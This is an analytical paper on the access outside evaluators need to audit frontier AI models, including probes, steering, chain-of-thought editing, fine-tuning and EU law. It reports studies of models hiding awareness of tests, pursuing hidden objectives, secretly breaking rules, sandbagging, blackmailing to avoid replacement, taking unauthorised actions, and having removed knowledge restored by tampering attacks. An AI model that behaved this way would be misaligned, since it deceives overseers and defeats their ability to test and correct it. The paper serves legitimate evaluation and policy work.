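### The 2024 argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues made the standard case against relying on queries in early 2024. As far as the public knew then, outside auditors of the leading models had received only black-box access and a few documents. The paper's main objection is that a model has too many possible inputs to search, so auditors choose prompts by rules of thumb and the results depend on those choices. Earlier research had found that such tests tend to miss jailbreaks and backdoors.

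The paper illustrates the alternative with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. The auditor can query the model and collect conversations in which it doesn't adjust them, but it might in the next one. An auditor who can also see the model's activations, its internal numbers, can train a classifier to guess from them whether the user has sounded conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no information about the user's politics to base its flattery on, which is evidence about untested conversations as well.

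The example is less informative when the classifier succeeds. A capable model that follows a conversation will probably represent the user's politics somewhere, so the classifier will usually succeed. That would not show that the model uses the information to flatter the user.

Casper and colleagues based their argument on a survey of techniques. They did not give auditors different levels of access to the same model and count what each found. Some of their strongest examples come from image recognition, where gradient attacks work especially well because pixels, unlike words, can be changed slightly. Google argued the opposite in 2021, telling EU legislators that there would "always be better methods" than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated, and the AI Act later listed source code among the things the Commission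 may request.

The paper also predates the models that write out long reasoning before they answer. It warned only that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. Evaluators now rely heavily on models' written reasoning, so its reliability matters much more than in 2024.

### Reading and editing the chain of thought

Charnock and colleagues classify access to the raw chain of thought as black-box access, but an evaluator can learn much more from it than from the answer. When a model fails a chemistry question, its reasoning may contain a mistaken calculation, a decision to refuse, or a plan to get the answer wrong on purpose. A developer's summary might leave out the sentence that shows which of these happened, so evaluators ask for the full text.

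METR (2025) studied how far an evaluator can trust a model's chain of thought to reveal its use of clues. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. A model that has to work through several steps in writing leaves those steps for the evaluator to read, but it may use a simpler clue without mentioning it.

Evaluators' access to models' reasoning has improved since the o3 evaluation. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had access to the model's raw chain of thought and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards.

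Reasoning text is also the main way to detect evaluation awareness, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all written that they might be in a test. But an evaluator can't tell from such a remark whether the model would otherwise have behaved differently. To find out, the evaluator has to change the remark and see whether the model's behavior changes.

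Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning that o3 had generated and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Removing speculation about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such speculation lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The starting rates differ, probably because researchers can remove speculation only from runs that contain it and insert it only into runs that do not.

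The experiment is good evidence that awareness of the test caused some of o3's good behaviour. Any edit might disturb a model a little, but a general disturbance would not easily explain changes in opposite directions. The result also allows a rough estimate of how far awareness can distort a test. If a model recognises a share *a* of its tests, then:

measured rate = *a* × (rate when aware) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when unaware)

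With o3's figures and *a* at one half, an evaluator would measure a covert action rate of about 18.7 per cent, but the rate would be 24.2 per cent when the model suspected nothing.

Apollo Research uses this experiment in its case for white-box access, but the experiment requires only the raw chain of thought and an interface that lets the evaluator edit it and have the model continue from there. It doesn't require activations or gradients. Charnock and colleagues' list of access methods includes viewing the reasoning but not editing it, so a contract that copied the list would not clearly cover this test. Even with the right interface, the evaluator can't delete the model's recognition of a test if the model never writes it down.

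### How evaluators read and change the internals

The simplest internals to read are the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. Suppose a model gets most of 200 four-option virology questions wrong. An evaluator who sees only the answers may conclude that the model has little knowledge of virology. Access to the logits would also let the evaluator check how often the correct option ranked second. If the model's choices were random, the correct option would rank second in about a third of the wrong answers. If it ranks second in 90 per cent of them, the test score probably understates the model's knowledge.

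With a related tool, the logit lens, the evaluator multiplies a middle layer's activations by the matrix that normally turns the final layer's activations into logits. The highest-scoring tokens roughly indicate what the model represents at that point, which can include an answer it does not go on to give.

A probe looks for one particular thing in the activations, such as a sign that the model recognises a test. A simple version takes five steps:

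1. The evaluator writes pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, but only one prompt in each pair presents it as a test.
2. The model reads every prompt, and software saves its activations, *h*, at one layer.
3. The evaluator averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that points from "ordinary" towards "test".
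4. For a new conversation, software multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in *v* and adds the products. A high total means that the activations resemble those from the test prompts.
5. The evaluator uses conversations known to be ordinary to decide how high a total should count as a warning.

For example, if *v* and *h* each had three numbers instead of thousands, with *v* = (2, 0, −1) and *h* = (3, 5, 1), the score would be 6 + 0 − 1 = 5. The evaluator needs activations for both the practice prompts and the real test, but doesn't need to copy the weights or calculate a gradient.

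Steering uses the same list of numbers to change the model's behaviour. While the model runs, software replaces the activations *h* with *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* strengthens the representation and a negative one weakens it, so an evaluator can suppress a model's representation of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Too large a change produces garbled text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a small group of partners in April, reports that odd outputs stayed negligible only for changes up to about a tenth of the activations' usual size.

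A newer method turns activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, describes a set of activations in words. The second, a shortened copy, rebuilds the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

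The access that these methods need differs considerably.

| Method | What the evaluator needs | Category |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading the reasoning** | Raw chain of thought | Black-box |
| **Editing the reasoning** | An interface that continues from altered reasoning | Usually unlisted |
| **Logits** | An interface that returns the scores | Grey-box |
| **Logit lens** | Activations from chosen layers and the output matrix | Grey-box or white-box |
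| **Probe** | Activations from at least one layer | Grey-box or white-box |
| **Steering** | Power to change activations as the model runs | White-box |
| **Verbaliser** | Activations, plus the developer's verbaliser or permission to train copies of the model | White-box |

A developer could also offer steering as a switch that suppresses test awareness, without showing the evaluator any activations. Apollo Research asks for such a switch wherever the developer uses one itself. The evaluator would then depend on the developer's choice of direction *v*, and could not tell whether a weak effect was due to the model or to a badly chosen direction. An evaluator who can read activations can compute a second direction and compare the two. Sharing even logits carries some risk for the developer, because a recipient may be able to work out details of the model's design from them.

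### Unwritten awareness in Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published the most direct evidence that activations reveal something the chain of thought leaves out. Its staff examined conversations in which an automated investigator had put Mythos Preview through risky scenarios, excluding those whose setup openly mentioned testing. They applied a verbaliser to the activations at the start of each of the model's replies. Its output showed no sign of evaluation awareness in 83.0 per cent of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent and some awareness in 7.6 per cent.

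In most of the turns where the model had some awareness of being tested, it wrote nothing about it. Apollo Research gives rates of 6.5 per cent for unwritten awareness and 0.8 per cent for written awareness. In one scenario, a simulated user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium through a shopping assistant. Mythos Preview refused and reasoned about the real dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbaliser's descriptions included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". An evaluator with only the model's text would have had no reason to suspect that the model recognised the test.

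Anthropic checked the verbaliser against about 2,700 turns from its employees' ordinary coding sessions. It flagged awareness in seven of them (about 0.3 per cent), so it was not finding awareness everywhere. However, coding sessions are less dramatic than the test scenarios, and Anthropic accepts that real high-stakes conversations might produce more false alarms. A separate probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

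Awareness in 7.6 per cent of turns would not distort an average much. If it affected behaviour as strongly as it did in o3, the formula above would give a measured rate of 23.4 per cent instead of 24.2. The greater concern is that unwritten awareness was particularly common in certain scenarios, including those about self-preservation when facing shutdown. An evaluator testing whether a model would resist being switched off might therefore be relying on scenarios that the model more often recognises as tests. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores on these scenarios, which is somewhat reassuring.

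Steering provided a more direct check. In an early version of the model, Anthropic suppressed three representations related to testing and monitoring. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The results were fairly favourable to Anthropic, but an outsider who could only send queries could not check them.

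Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed similar awareness of being tested without writing it down. The verbaliser flagged this awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. To check that the tool was detecting awareness, the researchers rewrote prompts to make them more realistic. The flagged share stayed the same or fell in all 11 rewritten evaluations, though several differences were within the margin of error.

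The tool also missed some awareness of being tested. In a scenario where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the model's own text revealed this awareness more often than the verbaliser did. The researchers had sampled only 50 of the several thousand tokens in each answer, so they could easily have missed the relevant passage. Verbalisers also invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust themes that recur across many tokens more than any single statement, and they do not treat the flagged share as an estimate of how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

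### The search for a hidden objective

These studies measured what a developer's own staff could see. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to pursue a hidden objective, giving answers that its reward model (the program that scores answers during training) would score highly. They then tested whether auditors with different kinds of access could find that objective.

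The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a nonexistent Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 preferences that all reward models share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal what it was doing.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the objective. The unsuccessful team could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. This is the clearest comparison of auditors with different access to the same model, but it covered only one model and only one team without deeper access. It also doesn't show how much the weights helped apart from the training data.

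Later work suggests that much of the audit's success came from access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with AI agents and varied their tools. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training did well by searching alone, and adding a verbaliser did not improve their results. Without any training data, agents with a verbaliser could still identify the root cause, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of simpler features, did not reliably help in any of the setups.

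The verbaliser mainly helped agents connect the odd behaviours they found to the model's attempt to exploit its reward model. It did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. Queries could reveal that a model puts chocolate in an omelette or avoids recommending doctors, but an evaluator who also learns why has a better chance of knowing which other harmful behaviours to look for.

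To get this result, the researchers built the verbaliser from a copy of the model under investigation, which an outsider could do only with the weights or extensive permissions on the developer's servers. The result also depended on the choice of layer, since verbalisers trained on a later layer often described individual habits but did not mention the reward model.

### When internal tools mislead

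Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a much larger set of models. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in each of 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model using one extra tool at a time. It made 16 attempts per model with each tool and could offer ten guesses per attempt.

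| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 35.5% |
| **Raw text for the model to continue, in many varied forms** | 58.0% |
| **Replies the model wrote in the user's place, from many varied prompts** | 53.2% |
| **Opening words for the model's answers, in many varied forms** | 51.6% |
| **Steering towards honesty** | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use activations. Steering made the audits worse because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but the same tools lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

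This seriously challenges the claim that deeper access improves audits. But Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and a stronger investigator might make better use of the same readings. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence even when a tool supplied it. They also caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise more gradually in ordinary training.

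The successful black-box tools need more access than an ordinary account provides. The evaluator must be able to write the first words of the model's answer, send text without the usual chat format, or have the model write the user's side of a conversation. Many commercial interfaces do not allow all of this. A law that guarantees only "queries" could therefore leave evaluators without the best query methods.

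Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give one reason why internal tools help in some audits but not in others. They planted racial, gender and age biases in a small model's answers to medical questions and had an AI auditor examine 163 versions of the model. All three internal tools helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. With queries alone, the auditor did better when the model's written reasoning stated the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor who can read the chain of thought may therefore need little else when the model states its bias there.

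Wang and colleagues also show that the results depend on how researchers plant a fault. Some training methods damage a model's general abilities, which can make a tool such as the logit lens look less useful than it would be on an undamaged model. Others leave obvious traces in the activations, which makes white-box tools look better. Experiments on planted faults are therefore an uncertain guide to commercial models, whichever kind of access they seem to favour.

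Sandbagging is harder to detect than most planted habits, since a sandbagging model can look like an ordinary weak one. In an exercise run by Britain's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team had to work out which ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second team classified only one of the five correctly using queries and probes. After a further round in which it could also train the models, it got two right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

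The auditors' tests of outputs missed a sandbagging model and cast suspicion on honest ones. Probes did better, detecting deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but harmless quirks in honest models also set them off. The exercise was deliberately difficult, because the team that built the models designed them to defeat the auditors. It also involved only one team of auditors, so it cannot give a reliable error rate for probes. It does suggest that a regulator should treat a probe score as a reason to investigate further, not as sufficient grounds to fine a developer or block a release.

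### Which findings justify a legal right

The evidence is strong enough to justify giving evaluators a general right to the raw chain of thought of any model that produces one. METR's work on clues and the medical-bias study both suggest that reading it catches many problems, and the o3 experiment is a good reason to include the power to edit it. The right should explicitly cover the unsummarised text. Otherwise, a developer could argue that the summary is the output and that evaluators already have it.

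A right to access activations has to be justified on narrower grounds. The Mythos Preview results support it best where an evaluator has to judge whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, as with questions about deception, sabotage and resistance to shutdown. The Commission could cite those results as a specific reason why queries would be inadequate in an investigation of loss of control, and an evaluator could cite them under the Code of Practice.

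The hidden-objective audit gives weaker support for access to activations in particular, because training data served a similar purpose. A developer could cite the audit to argue for giving evaluators searchable training data instead. That argument would fail where the training data does not reveal the problem, and nobody can know in advance whether it will.

For dangerous capabilities, the case for access to activations is weaker still. Logits and probes may indicate that a model is hiding knowledge, but the sandbagging exercise shows that they can be quite unreliable. In that exercise, further training brought out hidden ability more effectively.

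Apollo Research wants evaluators to receive activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, even if the model rarely writes about it. It also says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present. Together, these positions would require activations in every evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with rules that limit access to what is necessary. Apollo Research also carries out such evaluations and would benefit from the access it recommends. A rule that ties access to the question under investigation would be easier to defend, and would still cover cases where a model's good behaviour could be a response to the test.

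The poor results for internal tools in *AuditBench* do not defeat the case for such a rule, because an evaluator can set aside a misleading tool but needs the right to activations to use one that works. The results do weaken any claim that activations are necessary for finding bad behaviour in general, and the developer bears the cost of building a secure way to provide them. An evaluator has a stronger case for access when the developer has used activations to argue that its model is safe, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because checking that argument requires similar access.

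## Fine-tuning and versions without safeguards

No matter how much access evaluators have to a model's internals, their results depend on which version of the model they test. If the released product refuses a question, the evaluator learns little about what the model knows.

Filters can also lower a score without the evaluator noticing. *FUSE* (2026) presents a framework for testing dangerous capabilities and covers twelve models. Some are behind filters that block a request and return nothing, and the share of empty replies ranged from zero to 78.6 per cent. An evaluator who marked every empty reply as a failure could wrongly conclude that a heavily filtered model lacks the knowledge being tested. The paper therefore recommends counting empty replies separately from explicit refusals.

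Abilities hidden by safeguards matter because the safeguards can be removed or bypassed. A developer may relax a filter after customers complain, or a user may find a jailbreak. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without its filters and can train it to stop refusing. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU Code's safety chapter, lists vulnerability to theft and to "adversarial removal of guardrails" among the possible sources of systemic risk.

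### Three questions that need different versions

Suppose a version without safeguards answers 80 of 100 hard virology questions correctly, while an unskilled but persistent user gets two useful answers to the same questions from the released product. The first result is an estimate of the model's ability, and the second of the risk that remains with the safeguards on.

Neither figure measures how well the safeguards would withstand a skilled attacker. Testers assess this by attacking the product and recording how much time and expertise each success takes. The low figure may be a fair guide to the public risk if experts need months to get past the safeguards, but if a student can do it in an afternoon, the product is nearly as dangerous as the version without safeguards.

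| Question | Version to test | Error from testing the wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| **What is the most the model can do?** | Fewest safeguards, sometimes after fine-tuning | The released product may refuse and so seem less able |
| **How much harmful help can users still get?** | The product exactly as users will have it | A version without safeguards overstates the risk |
| **How hard are the safeguards to defeat?** | The product, with a switch for each safeguard | With everything on, testers may not know which safeguard stopped an attack |

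Charnock and colleagues note that developers sometimes publish only results from tests with safeguards on. These results can make a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone later found a jailbreak.

### What each version shows and how it can mislead

Switching off the filters is the simplest change because the developer doesn't have to train anything. The weights stay the same, so any clear rise in the score comes from removing the filters. But the model may still refuse, so a low score could reflect either refusal or inability.

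A helpful-only model avoids most refusals, but it may differ from the released model in other ways. For example, a developer might make it from an earlier checkpoint that missed the last round of coding training. It would then accept every hacking task but fail some that the released model could complete after a jailbreak. An evaluator can check for this by giving both versions harmless tasks of similar difficulty, such as fixing ordinary software bugs. If the helpful-only version does clearly worse, its score on dangerous tasks probably understates what the released model can do.

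Training a model not to refuse does not necessarily make it perform as well as it can. In the sandbagging exercise by Taylor and colleagues, the auditors trained the models to answer harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tests also fell. Earlier studies had recovered hidden ability through fine-tuning, often with training examples much closer to the test questions. Taylor and colleagues warn that training against refusal may remove only open refusals, leaving a model that complies but covertly underperforms.

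A helpful-only model is also a poor guide to the public version's harmful tendencies. If it readily helps with fraud, the reason may be its special training, and the public version could behave quite differently.

A checkpoint from before safety training has no learned refusals to undo. Evaluators can compare it with the released model to test a developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge. However, the checkpoint may predate the training that taught the model to follow instructions or use tools, so it could fail a hacking task because it lacks those skills, even if it has the relevant knowledge. If a developer mixes safety examples into all its later training, there may be no checkpoint that has the model's full abilities but not its refusals.

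Fine-tuning lets evaluators change the model themselves instead of relying on the version the developer chooses. Fine-tuning on a few examples may be enough to overcome refusals or deliberate underperformance. Longer training can also teach the model things it did not know, in which case the evaluator is measuring what an attacker could build from the weights, which may exceed what the released model can do. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable for models that other people can modify. These include open-weight models and models such as GPT-4o, which customers could fine-tune through a Microsoft service.

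### Knowledge that prompts failed to recover

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared attacks that use prompts with attacks that change the model itself in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They took a small open model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case knowledge of hazardous biology. They had 65 versions to attack, including one model from earlier work.

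They then used 11 attacks to try to recover the knowledge. Five changed only the input, while six changed the model's activations or weights. The researchers measured success with a multiple-choice biology test on which guessing would score about 25 per cent. The original model scored 70 per cent. These are the results for the best version from four of the eight methods:

| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best change to the model |
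|---|---|---|---|
| **Erasure of Language Memory** | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| **Representation Rerouting** | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| **Random Misdirection for Unlearning** | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| **Tamper Attack Resistance** | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The best prompt attack on Representation Rerouting recovered about 5 per cent of the lost score, while the best change to the model recovered about 91 per cent. Tamper Attack Resistance was much more robust, but models trained with it often had serious trouble writing fluently.

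The models had most likely kept much of the knowledge. Although some of the fine-tuning text was about biology, the runs were probably too short to teach the models the answers. None lasted more than 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by over 25 percentage points.

These results also matter for closed models, whose weights attackers do not have. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute supplied a further prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions. A score after fine-tuning therefore usually doesn't understate what a clever prompt might extract, including one that nobody has yet invented. Changes to the model helped less in predicting exactly how well prompt attacks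 would succeed, and including them raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83.

All 65 versions came from one small model, and larger models may behave differently. The researchers also tested nine versions that various groups had fine-tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning tended to beat prompts on those versions too.

### Fine-tuning against deliberate underperformance

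*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning on correct answers the most widely used way to bring out ability that a model is hiding. The evidence comes mainly from password-locked models, which researchers train to do badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. They can then use the phrase to measure the hidden ability.

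Taylor and colleagues found that prompting did not reliably recover this ability, but training on a single correct answer from the test brought out the full performance of both sandbagging models. A higher score after fine-tuning does not prove sandbagging, however, because fine-tuning often raised scores too far. One sandbagging model, Oak, gained 35 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges, although the password raised its score by only 13. An honest model gained 10 points on a science test. Most models learned to win nearly every game of noughts and crosses, because the opponent always responded in the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

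The choice of training examples also matters. Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and training it on other subjects did not restore its skill. The auditors missed Oak during the exercise because they ran out of time to set up training on tool-use tasks. A contract that allows fine-tuning only on unrelated, harmless data could therefore prevent an evaluator from exposing a model that hides one dangerous skill.

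*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a partial alternative to fine-tuning. The method sets one component of a model's activations close to the value it has when the model performs honestly. In 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the gap between sandbagged and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning. A component identified with school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects, so evaluators might not need dangerous training data.

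However, the right component depended on whether the underperformance came from a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and an evaluator may not know which. The method also needs access to the model's internals. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that similar methods require access to the weights, and that evaluators with that access can already use fine-tuning. The paper adds that a malicious developer could train a model to resist these newer methods.

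All of this evidence comes from models that sandbag because researchers made them. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals. The success of fine-tuning on these models is a good reason to let evaluators try it, but a low score after fine-tuning would not rule out hidden ability.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

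Fine-tuning can also provide reassurance. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that these versions performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" risk threshold in both areas.

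OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that malicious users could fine-tune an open-weight model, so a rigorous risk assessment should cover the changes they could feasibly make. OpenAI also compared the larger gpt-oss model with other open models and found that, on most biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near its level. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

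This is useful evidence that a developer can deliberately make a dangerous version of a model and learn from it before release. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision itself. It also used its own training software, which it called "field-leading". An outside team with weaker tools and less computing power might have reached a lower score and mistaken it for the model's limit, so a right to fine-tune is much less useful without engineering support.

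### Whether EU law reaches these versions

Under the Code of Practice, evaluators should receive, among other things, the model versions with the fewest safeguards. The European Commission's regulation on access does not mention these versions, although Uuk had asked for a clear statement that the Commission's powers cover the model both before and after safeguards are added. He argued that testing only the released configuration could miss abilities that matter for systemic risk. A developer could now argue that the Commission considered and rejected the idea. But the regulation's list of access types is open-ended, so the Commission may have thought the addition unnecessary.

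The reference to "all levels of access granted to employees" fills much of the gap where such a version already exists. If a company's staff use a helpful-only model to test for biological risks, the same level of access for the Commission would include that model. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation. Anthropic had used helpful-only variants when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 for risks from biological and other weapons, and OpenAI mentioned such variants for GPT-5. Five of the eight, including Meta and xAI, had reported no elicitation methods. The phrase gives the Commission little help with a company whose staff never use a helpful-only model.

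Article 92 covers only "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a developer could also argue that this excludes a separately trained helpful-only model. The Code's glossary defines "model" more widely. That definition applies only to the Code's safety chapter, but a signatory would find it awkward to argue for a narrower one before the Commission.

The strength of the Commission's case would differ from one version to another:

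- **Filters off.** This is the clearest case, because the weights are the same and the regulation's ban on constraints covers filters that block test prompts.
- **Helpful-only.** Refusal training is harder to describe as a constraint on access, since it is part of the weights under examination. The employee standard gives the Commission a better argument.
- **Earlier checkpoint.** The developer must provide "all the elements" of the model that are necessary for the evaluation. It could say that an old checkpoint is no longer an element of the model, and the answer is uncertain.
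- **Fine-tuning.** The regulation mentions modifying the system's state "during interaction", which suggests temporary changes. A demand to fine-tune would have a firmer basis in the reference to model weights.

The Commission can specify the model version in its access decision. If the purpose of access is to find the upper limit of a dangerous ability, the Commission can probably obtain an existing helpful-only model, though an explicit rule would have avoided the argument over this. Uuk suggested leaving the exact configurations to technical guidance, which the Commission could still issue without amending the regulation.

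### Whether a developer must create a missing version

Neither the European regulation nor the Code expressly requires a developer to train a new version for an evaluator. The Code's commitment covers only existing versions, and the regulation requires developers to give access to a model, which is different from making one. A company could therefore avoid having to hand over a helpful-only model by never producing one.

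A signatory would still have to keep its promise to match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model. If those people could remove the model's refusals, a developer that tested only a version with refusals would struggle to show that it had kept this promise. It could meet the standard by other means, such as strong jailbreaks, but a helpful-only model might be cheaper and more reliable.

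If the Commission obtains access to the weights, it or its experts may also be able to create a version without safeguards by fine-tuning the model on the developer's servers. A private evaluator can negotiate a contract that allows fine-tuning whenever no helpful-only model exists. The evaluator then needs the skill and computing power to do the fine-tuning, but the developer can no longer block the test by saying that it has no such model to provide.

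A general duty to create worst-case versions would be excessive for minor updates. It would be easier to justify for a new flagship model, particularly before an open-weight release.

### Developers' concerns about misuse

A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to do harm. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack carried out with a helpful-only model. An honest evaluator could still leak the training data or the methods used to defeat the safeguards. Developers may also fear for their reputations, since the press could report an alarming answer from a test version as if it came from the public product.

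Testing can cause harm even when the evaluator isn't malicious. Two models took unauthorised actions during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. This supports developers who want a say in which tools an unsafeguarded model can use.

Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the model on their own servers, give each evaluator only the access the work requires and record who used it. Legal agreements can cover confidentiality. According to NIST (2026), developers already accept the risk in many of their dealings with CAISI. But CAISI's testers work for a government, and some can use classified facilities. A small private laboratory would have to show that it could handle such a model safely.

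These concerns justify conditions on how evaluators use a version without safeguards, but they are much weaker reasons to refuse access altogether, particularly if the developer's own staff already use that version. Unless someone tests it, neither the developer nor a regulator can judge how much damage a theft or a new jailbreak might cause.

A developer could also offer a narrower version, for example one that answers questions about biology but still refuses to help with hacking. That would reduce the harm from a leak or a dishonest evaluator. But the evaluator would need to compare this version with the released model on harmless biology questions, to confirm that the extra training had not made it worse at biology.

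## How much time evaluators get before release

Outside evaluators have often had only about a week to test recent models before release. Testing several versions of a model takes longer than testing one, and fine-tuning takes even longer.

### What the time is for

Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promises evaluation teams time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's network. The team may have to build a harder practice network, because earlier models already broke into the old one. It then finds that half the attempts fail because the model writes commands in a format the tools don't accept. After fixing this, the team runs the test many times and reads the transcripts to find out whether the model lacked the skill, refused, or passed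 by cheating.

Teams also need to repeat their tests to find out whether a score depends on the wording of one prompt. Under the Code's glossary, they can show a result is accurate by using large enough samples and rerunning the test with different prompts, safeguards and environments.

According to Charnock and colleagues, teams with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones, build special software around the model or repeat failed tests. They rely instead on public benchmarks and basic prompting, which can find obvious problems. Bugs that go unfixed can lower the scores. Haste can also exaggerate a danger, for instance when nobody checks whether an apparent success came from a flaw in the test.

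Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that Apollo Research received one checkpoint of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop.

### What the law says about length

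A developer that signs the Code promises to give evaluators enough time, given the risk, the evaluation method and how new that method is. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Some papers present this example as a requirement. Charnock and colleagues do so in one passage but describe it correctly in another.

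A developer could therefore give five days for an automated quiz that evaluators have already run on ten other models and still keep its promise. But a team that has to invent a test for a new kind of sabotage could argue that 20 days is too few. A signatory that routinely gives a week would struggle to explain why all its models are exceptions to what suits "most" cases. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for external evaluations, similarly calls at least 20 business days "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

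The Code doesn't specify when the period starts, so a developer might count days when the evaluators had documents but no working connection to the model. A contract can prevent this by starting the period on the day the evaluators' software first works with the model.

The European Commission's regulation on access sets no length for an evaluation. Uuk had asked for periods that match the model's complexity and risk and that the Commission could extend at any stage, though he didn't propose a number of days. The final text omits this, but the Commission can still set a length as a condition of access in its decision. A developer that ended access after a week would probably breach the ban on constraints that materially impede an evaluation. The Commission also has less need for a minimum period than private evaluators do, because it can evaluate a model that is already on the market, with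 no release date to meet.

In the United States, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to give auditors "timely" access, which concerns how soon the developer responds, not how long the auditor may work. The Act's licensed verifiers would work continuously, so their time would depend less on release dates. The federal review framework of August 2026 reportedly sets a maximum of 30 days.

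### Documented periods

Britain's AI Security Institute received a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Anthropic released the model a week later. Charnock and colleagues report that both the institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test it.

The institute found that the snapshot mentioned being tested, without prompting, 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research saw little deception but could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. The testers had not established how much this recognition distorted their results.

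The table gives documented periods for this and later models. Most come from a list by the blogger miclchen. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled the list from system cards and evaluators' reports, and miclchen then spot-checked it.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | September 2025 | AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
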